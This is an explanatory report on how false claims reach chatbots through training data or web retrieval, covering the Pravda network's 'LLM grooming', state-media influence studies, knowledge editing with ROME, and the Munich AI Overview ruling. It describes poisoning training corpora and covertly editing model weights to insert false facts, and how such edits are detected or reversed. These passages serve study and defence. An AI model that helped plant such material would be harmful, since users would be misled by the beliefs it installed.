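NewsGuard's description mixes the two routes. NewsGuard accuses the network of "infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, which suggests search, but describes grooming as saturating training data. Others then reported the audit as a finding about training. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network's content ends up in the training data of major chatbots, which may be true, but the audit didn't test it.

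Critics also objected to the figure of 33%. Al Jazeera's opinion piece *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* complained that NewsGuard had refused to share its prompts with journalists, and that two-thirds of the prompts either presented falsehoods as facts or were meant to provoke them. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the false claim with only a warning to be cautious. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI companies data on foreign influence operations, including this one.

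### Data voids

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a smaller test with neutral questions. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), 30 of which debunked the claim.

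The links came only from certain kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major news outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable pages and unreliable ones dominate. For example, few reputable outlets have written about whether NATO instructors are stationed in Odesa, so a search on the question may find mainly the sites that made up the story. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would also have appeared in answers to the broad questions.

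This is a reasonable explanation of the links, but a void alone isn't enough to produce a link. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda and Grok-2 gave the other six. ChatGPT and Gemini faced the same gaps in news coverage but never linked to Pravda. The choice of search engine, or the way a product filters its results, must matter too.

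The links also can't show whether grooming had worked through training, because a model can repeat a story it learned in training without citing anything. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 had no Pravda link. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, and it never linked to Pravda. It may have learned those claims in training, read them on pages it didn't cite, or accepted the question's premise. Asking Gemini the same questions with search off, along with a placebo question about an invented laboratory, would have helped separate these possibilities. Alyukov and colleagues used the public web interfaces to see what ordinary users see, and had no search-off condition.

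The sample is also limited because the 416 answers came from only 13 questions. Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers to each of three questions, so repeating a question added little information. A different set of questions could easily have produced a rate well above or below 5%. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary.

Their result doesn't necessarily contradict NewsGuard's. Most of NewsGuard's 151 false answers could have come from the 300 leading or malicious prompts, which have no equivalent in the later study. The web had also changed between the two studies. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false story that he had. When Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, no answer linked to Pravda. The neutral wording probably helped, but by then NewsGuard's report explaining that the story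 was false had been online for almost seven weeks, and it may have partly filled the gap in reliable coverage that NewsGuard had found.

NewsGuard doesn't seem to have replied to the study directly. It had no reason to reject the idea of data voids, which its co-chief executive, Crovitz, had already used in October 2024. *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* argued that misinformation sites were often the only news that AI models could access. In practice, deliberate grooming overlaps with false stories drifting into search results, though an article in Lawfare treats them as separate causes. Anyone who publishes thousands of articles on subjects that nobody else covers is creating data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial.

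The two sides disagree mainly about how common the problem is and whether Russia is responsible for it. Those questions matter less for tracing a particular answer, because in both accounts the chatbot retrieved the claim from a web page in the clearest cases.

### Chatbots and search engines in 2026

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard repeated some of this with newer products and published more of their method. The six chatbots they tested debunked about three-quarters of the 15 false stories, which came from Russia, China and Iran. An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

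NPR also put the questions to four search engines. A page of results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the false story. For this comparison, a chatbot's answer failed if it didn't challenge the story at all. Both standards are lenient, since a single accurate link or point was enough to avoid failure. The chatbots failed less often than the search results, while the AI summaries above the results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories they covered, but Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs.

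Chatbots and search engines pointed to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at similar rates, so the chatbots probably did better because of how they handled those sources. A false story about a petition to remove Taiwan's president shows how this handling can differ. When the testers asked how many people had signed the petition, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek a similar question in Mandarin in a separate 2026 audit, DeepSeek cited a May 2026 article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik as evidence that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

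Retrieval also supplied corrections. In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. A month later, all the chatbots in NPR's report rejected the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Their training is unlikely to have covered the attack by then, so they must have learned from the web who was responsible, or at least found enough there to doubt the question.

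Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the answers where it failed. Those sources may have caused the failures. But if few reliable outlets had covered a story, Claude would cite more state-aligned sources and make more mistakes even if the sources didn't affect its answers. Asking the same questions with the state-aligned sources removed from the context would distinguish the two explanations. It is too late to repeat the original test for some of the AI summaries, because Bing no longer generates a summary for the failed queries that NPR showed to Microsoft.

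Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about findings relevant to both training and retrieval. Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as the data-void account predicts. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

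### Chinese state media in training data

The best evidence that state media can influence models through training comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had written or selected. Most were newspaper articles based on government scripts, and the rest came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. The team then looked for matches among the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles.

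About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Waight and colleagues describe the total as 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but that compares copied text with pages on a single site. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, a fairer comparison, the ratio was still large at 12 to one.

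Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of the copies. Pravda's stories can also spread beyond the network's own sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports excluding those sites from the model's training data, but DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited them, so some of their claims could still reach a model through Wikipedia.

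To see whether commercial models had learned this material, Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models and found much higher rates. The comparison with other phrases makes this stronger evidence that the models learned the material than a completed text alone would be. The test still can't show where a model learned a phrase, because official slogans appear on so many sites.

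The study's training experiment is more direct. It used Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX

All the copies then had the same instruction tuning in English. For each of 144 questions about Chinese politics, GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with that of a model without the Chinese training and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked each copy's answer about half the time. After 6,400 articles, it picked the answer from the copy trained on scripted articles almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

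After 64,000 documents, the difference was easy to see in individual answers. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on ordinary web pages said yes, while the copy trained on scripted news said that China is a democratic country.

No retrieved page could have caused this, and the three training sets help separate the effect of the scripts from the effect of training on Chinese news in general. But the conditions favoured a large effect, because Llama 2's original training data included relatively little Chinese and the scripted articles came near the end of its training, when new material tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how closely this resembles the training of a commercial model.

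They therefore looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models by asking questions in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question had been in. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75% of the time. On other questions, the figure was 53%, which is close to chance. GPT-3.5 had no web search, so the difference probably came from its training, though part of it may reflect ordinary Chinese writing rather than propaganda.

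The pattern extends to other countries and newer models. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a test of GPT-5.5 on 38 countries. Answers in a country's own language favoured the people in power more when its media were less free. With a recent model, the tester has to make sure search is off, because a question in Turkmen would also retrieve pages in Turkmen, and the bias could come from those pages instead of training.

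These experiments measured how favourable the answers were, not whether the model repeated a particular false story. A model could praise China's political system without having learned anything about a petition in Taiwan.

Later training can also change a model's political answers in unexpected ways. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four open models fine-tuned from the same base model for different language communities. They asked each model about ten disputed wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The model tuned for Ukrainian users was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when the questions were in Russian, and the one tuned for Russian users rejected it most strongly. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but an investigator can't assume that a model's weights favour the side of its intended users.

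### State media from 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined both training and live retrieval in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They built a dataset, WorldStateMedia, by extracting 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a large open collection of training data, and its multilingual counterpart. They labelled each outlet as independent, like the BBC, or government-controlled, like Russia's RT.

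In English, the controlled outlets' share of all state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, while state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying these shares shows that controlled outlets grew only slightly, from about 0.14% of English pages to 0.18%, while independent outlets fell from 0.22% to little more than 0.01%. The change was steepest after mid-2024, which Li and colleagues attribute to independent outlets blocking web crawlers.

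State media supplied a much larger share of the pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. In both languages, more than half of these pages came from controlled outlets. In Chinese, state media supplied only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The figures are compatible because WorldStateMedia counts only pages on the outlets' own sites, and most of the matches in CulturaX were copies on other sites.

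FineWeb's size also gives a rough idea of whether Pravda's output could matter in training. Assuming an average article has 500 tokens, 3.6 million articles contain 1.8 billion tokens, equal to 0.012% of the 15 trillion in FineWeb's English collection. That is 12 times the share of medical falsehoods that made Alber and colleagues' models more harmful. The real share must be lower than 0.012%, because the network publishes in dozens of languages, crawlers miss pages and developers remove duplicates. GPT-4o's training data also ended in June 2024, too early to include about half of that year's articles. Still, the volume is large enough to make grooming through training plausible.

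To test the retrieval route, Li and colleagues used 720 questions asking which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. The questions were in English and in the languages of the countries claiming each territory. Four models answered with no documents, with Wikipedia articles, or with articles from state media. In some runs, the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in, so a question in Russian came with Russian state media. In others, they came from every country with a claim.

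State media articles moved the models' answers towards the publishing country's claims. The effect was strongest when the retrieved articles all came from one country and were in English, which governments use mainly to address foreigners. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so the retrieved articles must have caused the change. Retrieving articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages.

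Giving the models state media lowered their accuracy in eight of 16 combinations of model and source, left it about the same in six and raised it in two. Giving them Wikipedia raised it in seven of eight cases, but the correct answers came from Wikipedia, which gave it an obvious advantage. The experiment also used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave them state media whether or not an ordinary search would have found it.

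None of these studies tested the same chatbot on the same Pravda stories with search both on and off. A tester could do this with narrow stories that the network published well before the model's training cutoff, alongside equally narrow placebos. Even if the model had learned the stories in training, it might have learned them from the outlets that Pravda copies.

| Study | Route it tests | What it leaves undecided |
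|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Neither separately | Whether the false answers came from Pravda pages, other pages, training or the leading prompts |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Retrieval, through the links in answers | Where the 17 false answers without Pravda links came from |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | Neither separately, since every chatbot had internet access | Whether state-aligned sources caused the failures or only appeared alongside them |
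| Waight and colleagues, text matching and phrase completion | Training | Which pages the models learned from, and whether this affected their answers |
| Waight and colleagues, training experiment | Training | Whether the effect is as large in commercial models, and whether it extends to specific false claims |
| Kamińska and Klynina | Training, at the fine-tuning stage | Whether the pattern holds beyond four related models |
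| Li and colleagues, web page counts | Training | Whether a model trained on these pages repeats what they claim |
| Li and colleagues, disputed territories | Retrieval | How often an ordinary search returns such one-sided pages, and how newer models respond to them |

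## Repairing the fault and testing the repair

The source of a false claim determines who can remove it. Tarnwick can ask a website to correct a page, but only someone who controls the model can change its weights. The speeds and costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Source of the claim | Repair | Speed | Cost | Side effects and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web page | The site corrects the page, or the search company delists or demotes it | Hours to weeks | Low | Copies and stored snapshots survive, and delisting also hides anything accurate on the page |
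| A web page | Tarnwick publishes a correction | Days | Low | The correction has to repeat the claim, and search may not find it |
| Pretraining | A filter blocks answers that contain the claim | Hours | Low | It may also block accurate denials, and it misses rewordings |
| Pretraining | Knowledge editing | Hours | Low | Related facts may change, and later training may undo the edit |
| Pretraining | Unlearning, or more training on corrected documents | Days | Moderate | Other answers may change too |
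| Pretraining | Retraining without the false documents | Months | Very high | Reworded copies may get past the filter |
| Fine-tuning | Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint | Minutes to hours | Low | The model also loses everything useful it learned since then |
| Fine-tuning | Correcting the data and fine-tuning again | Days | Moderate | Errors from earlier stages remain |
| A synthesis error | Changing how the system combines sources | Days | Low to moderate | Answers may be slower, and some correct inferences disappear |

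If the claim came from a saved note or the standing instructions, the user or the deployer can simply delete it.

Before rolling back a fine-tuned model, the developer should compare checkpoints to find the stage at which the claim appeared. Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capitals showed that the latest stage isn't always the source.

Synthesis errors need a different kind of repair because no document is wrong. In the thermostat example, the deployer could instruct the model to report a recall only if a single source names both the company and the recall. Or it could have a second model check each claim against individual passages, which adds a model call per answer. Either measure would prevent the false claim of a Tarnwick recall. But if a safety notice named only the T2, either would also stop the model from correctly inferring that the notice concerned a Tarnwick kettle.

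### Correcting the web

Tarnwick should start with the forum post that the other pages copied. It should also publish a correction, since a small company's recall history is a likely data void. Models often answer from search snippets without opening the pages, so the correction should state the denial in its title and first sentence.

Chatbots can also put a claim back on the web. Suppose a language model writes a buying guide that mentions "reports of a T2 recall", a shop publishes the guide, and another chatbot then retrieves it. Liu (2026) simulated this process in *When Generated Information Returns*, using 12 facts and a false version of each. One fact was that NASA held a Mars briefing in Washington in 2015, and the false version changed the location to Houston.

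Four language models wrote short articles over five rounds. In the last three rounds, each writer received 12 items. Six gave the false version of the claim, two gave the correct version and two gave background. The remaining two were either articles from the previous round or outside material of the same length. In the final round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when the writers had received earlier articles and in 85 of 96 when they had received outside material, a difference of 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 13.5).

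Fewer articles endorsed the claim, 14 compared with 22, though this difference could be due to chance. A typical article reported that most community posts placed the briefing in Houston. This is more cautious than stating the location as fact, but it still gives the next writer the word "Houston".

Liu also tried removing the false detail from earlier articles, for example by changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". This barely helped. In one of two samples, 36 of 48 new articles contained the claim without rejecting it, whether or not the detail had been removed. The writers could still get the false version from the other items in the context. The test may also have missed an effect, because fewer than half of the earlier articles were suitable for editing and the rest were the same in both conditions.

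The mix of sources was artificial, with three times as many false accounts as correct ones, and no search engine chose the sources. Still, the result suggests that Tarnwick would gain little by cleaning up AI-written articles while the forum post and its copies remained online.

### Finding a fact in the weights

If the claim is in the weights, the developer may try knowledge editing, which changes selected weights so that the model gives a different answer about one fact. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, designed mainly to study how models store facts. They first used a procedure called causal tracing to find the parts of the model that matter most when it recalls a fact. For the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", causal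 tracing takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the tester saves the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the tester adds random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so the model usually fails to answer "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, the tester adds the same noise but puts back one saved hidden state. The tester then measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

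The tester repeats the third run for each token and layer. The effect of a hidden state is

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in the 15th layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layers' feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, rather than from the attention heads. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

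### Changing it with ROME

ROME treats one matrix $W$ in a feed-forward part as a memory that turns keys into values. A key is a list of numbers that identifies a subject, and a value is a list of numbers that represents what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. It finds the key $k_*$ for "Space Needle" by putting the name after about 50 short random texts and averaging the numbers that reach $W$.
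2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the output of $W$. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$.

The formula for the new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

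The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, records which patterns are common among keys. Dividing by it reduces the change along patterns that many subjects share. The added part is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

To see what happens to other subjects, take any key $k$ and multiply it by the new matrix:

$$\hat W k = Wk + s\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

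For the Space Needle, $k = k_*$ and $s = 1$, so the output is exactly $v_*$. If another Seattle landmark had $s = 0.2$, its output would move by a fifth of the same change, which might or might not alter an answer. A subject with $s = 0$ wouldn't be affected at this layer.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false facts they wrote for the test. The first two columns show how often GPT-2 XL gave the new false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit shouldn't have affected.

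| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

ROME did much less damage than fine-tuning, but an edited model can invent support for its new fact. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with the first vaccine. If a developer taught a model that the T2 had a clean safety record, the model might likewise invent a safety certificate.

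ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's best-known landmark. Similarly, a developer who edits the answer to "Has Tarnwick recalled the T2?" may need another edit for "Which kettle did a company recall in March 2024?"

### What a successful edit proves

Causal tracing led Meng and colleagues to edit the middle layers, and the edits worked, which seems to confirm that those layers store the facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, edited each fact at several layers, and compared the tracing and editing results fact by fact.

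Edits did not work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects, though they should have if tracing shows where to edit. At the sixth layer, the one ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

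The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the rest, because edits scored above 96% on average at every other tested layer. That left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing did no better when Hase and colleagues measured success on reworded questions, where scores may have varied more, or when they used other editing methods. They suggest this is because an edit at one layer can override information that the model stores at another.

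Suppose a developer edits one layer and the model, with search off, stops mentioning the T2 recall. This proves that the edit was enough to change the answer, but not that the edited layer had stored the story, since an edit elsewhere might have worked as well.

A successful edit doesn't even prove that the model learned the story in training. CounterFact consists of statements that models are very unlikely to have read, and ROME installs them easily, so an edit doesn't need an existing memory and could just as well replace a guess. The developer could check this by editing the model's answer about the invented K4 recall. If that edit works too, success with the T2 is no evidence that the model had learned the story. Comparing the T2 with a placebo before any edit is better evidence.

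### Whether related facts change too

An edit should change everything that follows from the new fact and nothing else. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) describes six tests of this. In its main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

| What the test covers | Example | What should happen |
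|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's siblings | They now include Prince |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings | They now include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | They now include Carminowe, because Prince founded it |
| Other names | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | They now include Carminowe |
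| Other correct answers | Prince's sister Tyka Nelson | She is still his sister |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother | She stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. The edited models still averaged just 38% to 66%. They scored at least 87% when a question used another name for the same subject, but did poorly on most of the other tests.

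The most worrying result for a repair is the damage to other facts about the same subject. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 38% of questions about these facts, though it had answered all of them correctly before. A similar edit to remove the Tarnwick recall might also change the company's founding date. GPT-2 XL is an old and weak model, and larger models did better.

Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it beat ROME, a weight-editing method, by 29 percentage points on average. A deployer could likewise add a sentence about Tarnwick to the standing instructions, but it can't add one for every company that someone has lied about.

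Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of teaching Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used persuasive instructions, a recent editing method called AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and had another model argue that the fact was false.

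The edited models often repeated one part of the new fact but failed to use it in related tasks. Instructions worked well in ordinary tasks but often failed when someone challenged the model. Fine-tuning on documents did best both in ordinary tasks and under challenge, except for facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity. A correction about a small kettle maker contradicts almost nothing else a model has learned, so training on documents might suit Tarnwick's case. Without precautions, though, models trained this way brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions. A chatbot might, for example, tell people who ask about tea that Tarnwick has never recalled a kettle. Slocum and colleagues reduced this problem by tagging the synthetic documents and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

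### Whether edits last

A developer that repairs a model may later fine-tune it for another purpose. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested how unrelated fine-tuning affects earlier edits. They compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and kind of fine-tuning.

Most edits became less reliable after fine-tuning, but the size of the loss varied widely. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, Llama 2 gave the new answer 93% of the time. This fell to 58% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and to 22% after full fine-tuning. In GPT-J, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of 100 AlphaEdit edits only from 99.3% to 98.5%. A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning has either preserved or removed a repair.

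*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edits are fragile because they change only certain layers or rely on a single wording, whereas pretraining teaches a fact in many wordings and probably spreads it across layers. The study found that leaving the edited layer out of later training helped preserve the edit. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite. In their study, edits survived less well when they trained only the unedited layers than when they trained all layers. The two studies used different editing methods, which may explain the conflict.

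A model can also retain the original claim after an edit. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a set of weights that all edits depend on. For each model and editing method, they trained one mask that sets a fixed selection of the edited layer's weights to zero, between 4.5% and 15.3% of them. On edits that weren't used to train them, the masks made the model prefer its original answer 68% to 82% of the time.

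The same mask worked for unrelated facts, so it can't simply have stored the old answers. Holmov and colleagues concluded that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. An edit adds a strong signal that later layers attend to too heavily, so the original fact no longer affects the answer. This would also help explain why related facts often don't change.

Someone who has found the right prompt can recover the old answer without access to the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a short prefix that goes before a question. The strongest version, made of 16 vectors instead of words, restored the model's original answer for 80% of the edited facts that weren't used to train the prefix, across three models and five editing methods. A prefix of ordinary text restored 49%.

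These figures may overstate how much memory survives. The facts came from CounterFact, which has only 749 different answers for more than 20,000 subjects, so a prefix could get some facts right by favouring common answers. Baser and colleagues also needed 1,000 edited facts to train each prefix, and no customer will enter such a prefix by accident. Still, a developer that has edited out the T2 recall shouldn't tell Tarnwick that the model no longer contains it.

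### Detecting an edit

An investigator may also want to know whether somebody has edited a model, because the same methods can insert a false claim. For an open-weight model, the easiest way to check is to subtract the original weights from the suspect copy's weights. If the difference is a rank-one matrix in a single layer, somebody has probably used ROME.

Without the original, the investigator has to look for signs of the edit in the edited weights. ROME adds a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same vector, so the edit shifts every row of $W$ along one line. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this pattern to identify the edited layer, and how to infer from the edited matrix which relation the edit changed, such as a person's profession.

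Edited models can also assign unusually high probabilities to the inserted answers. Holmov and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 4.5%, compared with 87% for answers inserted by ROME. Anyone who can see token probabilities could notice this. In LLaMA-3.2, however, the probabilities were below 0.1% both before and after editing, so the sign would be hard to spot. None of these signs would identify a claim that the model learned from ordinary training documents.

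### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain text. Hase and colleagues tested a simple version that they call fact erasure, which changes the weights to make one answer less likely. For example, it lowers the probability that the model places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain. Tracing was again almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Erasure also doesn't determine what the model will answer instead, so a model that has stopped reporting a T2 recall might report a T2 lawsuit.

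Baser and colleagues note that retraining without the false documents gives the strongest guarantee, but they consider it infeasible for deployed models. Even retraining may not remove all the false information. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained a model without the evidence for certain facts, and it still contained many of those facts.

Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Training TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages, took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. Developers therefore usually filter the data for their next model instead of retraining the current one. *TildeOpen LLM* describes an unusually strict filter for Russian propaganda.

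The developers first filtered out web addresses on public and custom blacklists in every language, including the Pravda network and sites under EU sanctions. They still found strong anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text, so they used software to sort that text into 200 groups by topic. They then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

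The topic filter can catch copies on sites that the blacklists miss, but only if they are in Russian. It deletes accurate accounts of the war along with false ones. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural detail, for instance from Russian forums.

It is unknown whether the filter worked, because the developers didn't test how often the model repeats propaganda. They warn that it may still do so. They tested its grammar, reading comprehension, exam knowledge and translation, and how much of its training text it had memorised. They didn't train a second model without the filter, because of the cost, and they point out that suitable bias tests don't exist for languages such as Latvian and Estonian. A cheaper test would be to train two small models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and ask both about the network's stories with search off.

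### Testing with search on and off

Suppose the T2 recall is both in the weights and on a web page. Tarnwick asks 50 open questions about its kettles in each condition and counts the answers that mention the recall. (The numbers are invented.)

| State of the system | Search on | Search off |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Page taken down, weights unchanged | 18 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
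| Weights edited, page still online | 28 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Page taken down and weights edited | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

A developer who tested the edit only with search off would report complete success, but customers who use search would still see the false recall story in more than half of the answers. The model gets the story from the page, as it would any story it had never learned. Removing only the page also leaves many false answers, because the model can still produce the story from its training.

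Even the last row doesn't prove the repair is complete, because 50 answers can easily miss a rare claim. Tarnwick would need to ask about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of catching a claim that appears in 1% of answers.

The developer should also ask questions aimed at the known weaknesses of edits:

- the same fact in reverse, such as which company recalled a kettle in March 2024
- tasks that depend on the claim, such as recommending a safe kettle
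- other facts about Tarnwick, which should stay the same
- genuine recalls by other kettle makers, which the model should still report
- leading questions and unusual wordings, which may bring back a suppressed claim

The developer should repeat these tests after any further fine-tuning, which may undo the edit. Tarnwick should repeat the search-on test every few weeks, because somebody may post the story again.

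## Who is liable, and whether the source of the claim matters

Suppose Tarnwick loses customers because of the T2 story and wants somebody to stop it or pay for the damage. The legal rules generally depend on whose statement it was, what the defendant knew and what harm followed. Few depend directly on whether the false claim came from a model's weights or from a web page. But the source can affect all three factors, and it largely determines who has the evidence.

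### The Munich injunction

On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating a list of false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary. The case began with searches on 20 and 26 January for the publisher's name and *Betrugsmasche* (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. Both times, Google's AI Overview answered yes. The overviews described the alleged scam, advised readers what to do, and linked the publisher to companies it had no connection with. Both cited a law firm's article that was about a different business and didn't mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

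The publisher's lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers resent the complaint through an online form. According to the publisher, a search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. Google asked for more information two weeks later. At some point, new overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

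Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires a search engine to act only when somebody points out an obvious violation, because search engines mostly help people find what others have written. Google argued that this protection also covered its AI overviews. The Munich court disagreed, because an AI system that only Google controls evaluated the search results and presented them in its own wording and under its own headings. The court added that people can find their way around the web without the overviews.

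The court put most weight on the claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publisher with the other companies, so Google couldn't have been passing that claim on. The publisher couldn't have sued the websites either, because they hadn't made the claim. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious one might have no remedy.

This looks like a synthesis error, in which the model applied a warning about one company to another. The court didn't need to decide whether the model's weights had contributed to it, because this kind of injunction doesn't require the defendant to be at fault. A claim for damages under the same part of the German civil code would require intent or negligence, so the cause of the error would matter more.

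The court also prohibited some claims that may have had a source in customer reviews, such as that the publisher kept demanding money from customers who had already paid. These claims were damaging enough that Google had to show they were true, and reviews by unknown users weren't sufficient evidence. The court also held that Google had made the claims its own by rewording them. The same reasoning would probably apply if an overview reworded the T2 story from a forum post, although Tarnwick could then also pursue the person who wrote the post.

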